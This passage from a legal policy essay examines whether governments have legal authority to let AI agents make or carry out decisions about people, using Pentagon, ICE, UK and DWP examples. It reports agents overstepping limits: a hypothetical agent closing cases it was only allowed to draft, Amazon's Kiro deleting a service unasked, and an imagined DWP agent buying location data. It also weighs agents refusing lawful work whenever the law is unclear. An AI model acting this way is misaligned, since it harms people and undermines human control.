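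The Supreme Court has become less receptive to such adaptations since Freeman and Spence wrote. It now requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a "major question". Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* describes this doctrine, which the Court named in *West Virginia v. EPA*. A person whose face immigration officers scanned in the street could try to invoke it. They would first need standing, and would then have to persuade a judge that photographing and searching the faces of people inside the country is a major question.

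## What happens when the system is an AI agent or a frontier model

Most of the systems in the eight cases do one job, such as matching a face or averaging an income. An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and acting with little supervision. It usually runs on a frontier model that can do many jobs. Governments already use agents widely for office work, and older legal authority generally covers that. That authority is much more doubtful when an agent makes or carries out decisions about people.

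### What governments run now

In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer to its GenAI.mil platform. Staff describe a task in ordinary language and the tool builds an agent for it. These agents can perform multi-step tasks, draw on several data sources and be passed between teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. Staff built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). By mid-April they had used them about 1.1 million times, or roughly 11 times per agent, so many were probably experiments. Popular agents draft after-action reports and other routine staff papers, which a person is supposed to check.

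A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense, as evidence of safeguards, that the agents had a formal Authorization to Operate at Impact Level 5, which permits unclassified work. This security approval means the network can hold the data safely. That is enough for drafting a report on a training exercise, but it does not establish that an analyst may lawfully use an agent to examine particular people's records.

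Civilian agencies are at an earlier stage. *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) reports that the State Department is spending $17.3 million on agents for its help desk, research and scenario planning. The money comes from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a federal fund for IT projects. According to the fund, a person will review every automated decision. The Food and Drug Administration has offered agents to all its employees for work that includes product reviews and inspections. Its announcement cites no statute, presumably because the agency regards the agents as help for staff who already have the necessary powers.

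ICE's chief information officer, Dustin Goetz, told a conference in May that the agency made little use of agent features and was "not planning on it", according to FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026). But ICE is developing a platform called STELLA, short for Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents. In July, ICE's published inventory of AI systems still listed the platform as not deployed. ICE said it might add more uses once its developers start building on the platform (Wilkinson, 2026, *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*). The public can therefore learn from the inventory that STELLA exists before ICE has decided on all its uses.

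Federal agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, excluding those of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for the Brookings Institution, calls this definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It fits agents especially poorly because an agent can shape a decision through a dozen small steps, none of which is the principal basis for it. Even among the high-impact uses in operation, more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information on managing risks, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

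Britain is testing an AI agent for the public to use. In August 2025 the government invited bids under the Procurement Act 2023 for a "virtual companion" in its GOV.UK app (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*, 2025). It chose Anthropic, which says the assistant will first help people find work and training, and that users will control what it remembers. Anthropic cites UK data protection law for the handling of personal information.

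If a jobseeker asks the assistant to fill in a form, her permission is a fairly secure basis for doing so, but that permission would not let a benefits office search the same conversation for signs that she had claimed too much.

### How agents differ from earlier tools

An agency can use one general model in many programmes, each with its own legal limits. Under the Department of Homeland Security's AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, staff are to share models and code across the department and the rest of government. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that one office may adopt a model that another office reviewed for a different mission, even though the privacy analysis "might be entirely different" (Wilkinson 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Sharing saves money, but the legal review has to cover each use as well as the model.

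An agent can also combine permitted steps into something nobody approved. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical agent that drafts replies and routes cases at a public service desk. Some of these actions automatically mark a case as resolved in the ticketing system, so the agent closes cases before people get the help they asked for. Staff had authorised it to draft replies but not to close cases. According to Breaking Defense, something similar happened at Amazon's cloud business, where an agent called Kiro upgraded a service by deleting it and starting again without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage.

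Many agencies defend their software by calling its output a lead for an officer to check. That defence depends on the officer having time to check the output before anyone acts on it, and an AI agent with access to the right systems can act on it immediately.

Suppliers can also add features after lawyers have approved a system. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Agent Designer followed three months later. A lawyer who approved a chatbot in December would not necessarily have considered a tool that can take actions. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, and said further ChatGPT features would be "sequenced over time" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

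The agents in these public accounts mostly search, draft and sort. Agents that cut someone's benefit without a person's involvement are still only predicted, although staff shortages make them more likely. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. His remarks are evidence of pressure on human review, but not that any agency has let an agent control payments.

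### A hypothetical agent that recovers benefit overpayments

Suppose the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, tells an AI agent to find overpayments of universal credit and get the money back. The agent can search records, spend from a small budget, write letters and enter instructions in the payment system. One of the people it checks is a part-time cleaner in Leeds who has told DWP that she lives alone.

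The agent begins by comparing her claim with her earnings record. DWP has firm authority for this step, because it has to check claims and legislation lets the tax authority share earnings data with it. That authority doesn't cover data that DWP received for another purpose, such as a research study on homelessness, even if the agent's login also opens it. An officer might know not to look at that data, but the agent will look unless somebody has blocked its access or given it effective instructions.

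Her earnings are correct, but the agent finds that a man receives post at her address. If they live as a couple, they should have claimed jointly and she may have received too much. The agent buys location data from a broker to see where his phone is at night.

DWP's power to buy things covers the payment but not necessarily the use of the data. British data protection law requires a lawful basis for obtaining and using the data, and Article 8 requires a sufficiently clear rule for intruding on the man's private life. The Social Security Administration Act 1992 lets authorised individuals demand information for benefit investigations, but that power does not cover buying it, and an AI agent does not count as an individual. Unless DWP can identify another rule that makes such purchases foreseeable, it lacks the authority to obtain and use the data this way.

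The agent then drafts a notice stating that the cleaner owes £4,000. DWP needs no extra legal power for this if an officer examines the evidence and decides whether to send the notice. If the agent issues the notice itself, DWP could rely on section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. This resembles Australia's section 6A. The UK Parliament passed the 1998 Act long before AI agents existed, and it is unclear whether an officer who only sets a goal is "responsible" for the operation when the agent chooses the steps.

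Even if the 1998 Act applies, the decision has to follow the benefit rules. Whether two people live as a couple depends on how they share a household and their money, among other things. A phone's overnight location does not prove that they are a couple, just as averaging a person's annual income could not prove that they owed a welfare debt in Australia.

Finally, the agent starts taking money from her monthly payments. DWP may recover overpaid universal credit through these deductions, but only if there was an overpayment. It also has discretion over whether and how quickly to recover the money, so it has to be willing to consider hardship. An agent that always took the maximum because this served its goal best would "fetter" that discretion by applying a fixed rule where the law requires attention to the individual. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI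 in public law* (2026) lists fettering, unlawful delegation and the duty to give reasons as issues for challenges to automated decisions.

A manager might have approved each of the agent's tools separately without ever agreeing to their use in this sequence. Even a low error rate could also affect many people. DWP administered the claims of about 24 million people in the year to August 2024, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers. If an agent wrongly accused one in a thousand of them, it would accuse 24,000 people.

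### Who may decide for a minister

When British legislation gives a power to a minister, a civil servant normally exercises it. The courts accepted this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a case about a wartime order to take over a factory. They reasoned that ministers could not make every decision personally and answered to Parliament for what their officials did. Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that the law treats the official as the minister's "alter ego" rather than as a delegate. The usual limits on delegation therefore do not apply.

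DWP could argue that an agent is in the same position, since the minister remains answerable for it. But *Carltona* also assumes that the minister can choose an official of suitable seniority and hold that person to account, whereas an agent has no rank and cannot be disciplined. The 1998 Act also counts slightly against the argument, because Parliament would have had less reason to mention computers if they could already act as a minister's alter ego. A department without a similar provision would take a considerable risk by letting an agent make final decisions.

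Ministers must make some decisions personally and cannot leave them to officials or AI agents. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court overturned Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s because a junior minister had considered his detention order, which the law required the Secretary of State to do personally. Daly notes in *Escape from Carltona* that the importance of a decision about someone's liberty weighed in favour of reading the law this way.

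A 2023 Australian case, *Davis v Minister for Immigration*, is relevant to agents that only sort cases. Migration law gave the minister a personal power to intervene for individuals, and officials had been screening out requests. The High Court held that the instructions they followed exceeded what the law allowed. Daly quotes Justice Gordon's view that officials could not decide to use such a power or decide not to use it. An agent that chose which requests the minister saw could have the same problem, even if its supplier described it as a filing tool.

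These rules have little effect on an agent that searches records or drafts a letter for an official who then decides. *Carltona* concerns ministers and their departments, so delegation by local councils and independent regulators depends on their own statutes.

### Whether software makes a decision, and on what grounds

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer, Pintarich, a letter that appeared to let him settle his debt for about A$839,000, interest included. An official had typed information into a system that generated the letter. Pintarich paid, and the office then told him that it had never decided to cancel the remaining interest. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion,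 and that nobody had gone through the mental process.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt because automated systems increasingly made decisions without a human mental process. He also thought people should be able to rely on what an agency had told them. His view seems fairer to the taxpayer, because the majority's approach lets an agency disown a letter its own system produced, even though the recipient cannot know what an official had in mind.

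The majority's test could work for or against people when an agent handles their cases. If no official has reached a conclusion about the cleaner's debt, the agency may have no valid decision to enforce. But if an agent wrongly tells someone that they owe nothing, that may not be a decision either, and the agency could demand the money later. A provision such as section 6A avoids this problem by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. *Pintarich* is an Australian ruling on a particular tax power and does not bind courts elsewhere.

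A duty to give reasons is more demanding. English law imposes no general duty to give them, but statutes and fairness often require it, and someone who receives a universal credit decision can ask for reasons. The cleaner would need to know which facts DWP relied on and how they met the legal test. A language model can write a fluent explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe what led to the result. Brookings notes that staff can trace an unexpected answer from an ordinary database step by step, but may be unable to reproduce one from an AI system.

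The duty applies to the decision, so DWP would not normally have to explain each search or purchase that led to it. But the purchase of the man's location data may have decided the case, and reasons that left it out would be of little use to her on appeal.

### Limits on automated decisions in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A government can still make such decisions if a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. An agency might try to avoid this rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends, so that the decision is not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision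 if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent's recommendation that officials nearly always accept.

Britain has relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, public bodies can automate most of their significant decisions, but they must tell people about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a quick click of approval should not count as meaningful involvement. It sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matter for many benefit claims.

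The cleaner would therefore have a right to human help, but the 2025 Act would not stop DWP from letting an agent issue the notice. These safeguards may also come too late, since people have to spot the error and object first, as they did under Robodebt.

Neither set of rules treats every step an agent takes as a decision. Searching a file or buying location data usually falls under the ordinary rules on lawful basis and purpose limitation. Those rules may be the more important constraint on agents because they apply before anyone has been accused.

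### The major questions doctrine after the tariff ruling

In the United States, the major questions doctrine requires clear authority for powers of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that a 1977 emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

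The doctrine would probably not help a US equivalent of the cleaner. It concerns the power an agency claims, and Congress has clearly told benefit agencies to recover overpayments. Giving that work to an AI agent changes who or what does it but doesn't obviously create a new power. The argument would be stronger if an agency used AI agents to take on a new function, such as continuously monitoring every household that receives federal money, and cited a statute about keeping accounts as its authority.

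Military and intelligence uses would be harder still to challenge in this way. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the three dissenters in the tariff case, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Roberts rejected that limit, but a majority did not join him on that point. In most disputes over agents, a challenger would do better to argue that the agency has misread its statute. That argument could win votes from all six justices in the tariff majority, and it does not require the judge to find the question "major".

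### Proposed remedies

Requiring specific authorisation before use would settle many of these doubts. Legislators could authorise kinds of action, since no legislature could vote on each agent separately. Pentagon staff alone had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by June 2026, according to the department's AI office (CDAO, 2026). An agent that only read files and drafted letters could rely on existing powers, but an agent could reduce a payment, buy personal data or start an investigation only if a statute permitted it. Most office work would need no new authorisation, though officials would dispute the borderline cases.

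The frontier AI bills before Congress would do little about this, judging by Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The three main proposals would set up evaluations and a regulator that could block dangerous models. One draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. These rules apply to the companies that build models, so they might keep an unsafe model out of a benefits office but would not determine what the office could lawfully do with a safe one. Liability for unintended actions would not help the cleaner if the agency had intended the agent to recover the money.

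Expiry dates would make agencies return for permission with evidence of how an agent had performed. Permission can still be renewed without good evidence, as when France's parliament kept extending its camera trial despite inconclusive results. A stricter version would end the permission unless an independent evaluation found that the agent worked. Under Homeland Security's new policy, by contrast, the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses, and Bowman points out that a waiver has no expiry date. Waivers must still comply with the law and government-wide policy, but a time limit would put very little burden on the department.

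Agencies could also repeat the legal review when an agent's capabilities change. The Canadian guide recommends reassessing the risks if an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change, or if the legal framework does. Suppliers update models so often that a full review each time would be impractical, especially in departments that have lost staff. A change of permissions is a sensible trigger because somebody has to approve it. But a new model can behave differently with the same permissions, so the agency would also have to rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update.

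Logs are less contentious. Canada advises agencies to keep a record that the agent cannot alter, covering the tools it used, the actions it took and the approvals it received. The Australian Government requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, and suggests keeping records that auditors can trace back to the agent's actions. Each entry could also include the legal power behind the action. DWP would then have had to identify a power before the agent bought the man's location data.

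Logging a legal citation for each step would be of little use if the agent chose the citation itself, because a language model can easily produce a plausible section number. Lawyers would have to list the permitted actions and powers in advance, and the system would have to block anything not on the list. Even then, a citation would record what the agency believed, and a court might disagree. The logs would also contain a great deal of personal data and need protection. They would still give an appellant or an auditor a record of the legal basis for each step, which Robodebt's victims lacked.

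Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose a different safeguard in *Law-Following AI*. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break the law, even when ordered to. They are particularly concerned about government, where an official who wants something illegal done has usually needed other people to do it, and some of those people refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that check. They therefore suggest that the law could require agents to be law-following before governments use them in important roles.

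The proposal is most convincing for plainly illegal orders, such as falsifying evidence or ignoring a court's ruling. It is much less convincing for the disputes in the eight cases, where nobody could be sure what an old statute allowed. Federal judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, so an agent asked to carry out that order would have had no settled answer to follow. An agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would block lawful work and give its developer considerable influence over government. The Pentagon made much the same objection to Anthropic's contract terms. But if the agent went ahead whenever an official had a plausible argument, it would have helped with most of the practices that courts later rejected.

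As a workable compromise, the agent could refuse clear violations and refer doubtful cases to a named lawyer, with the question and answer recorded. That would preserve some of the resistance that a reluctant official provides. But it would work only if the agency had enough lawyers to answer and those lawyers were free to say no. Robodebt went ahead despite a department lawyer's written doubts.
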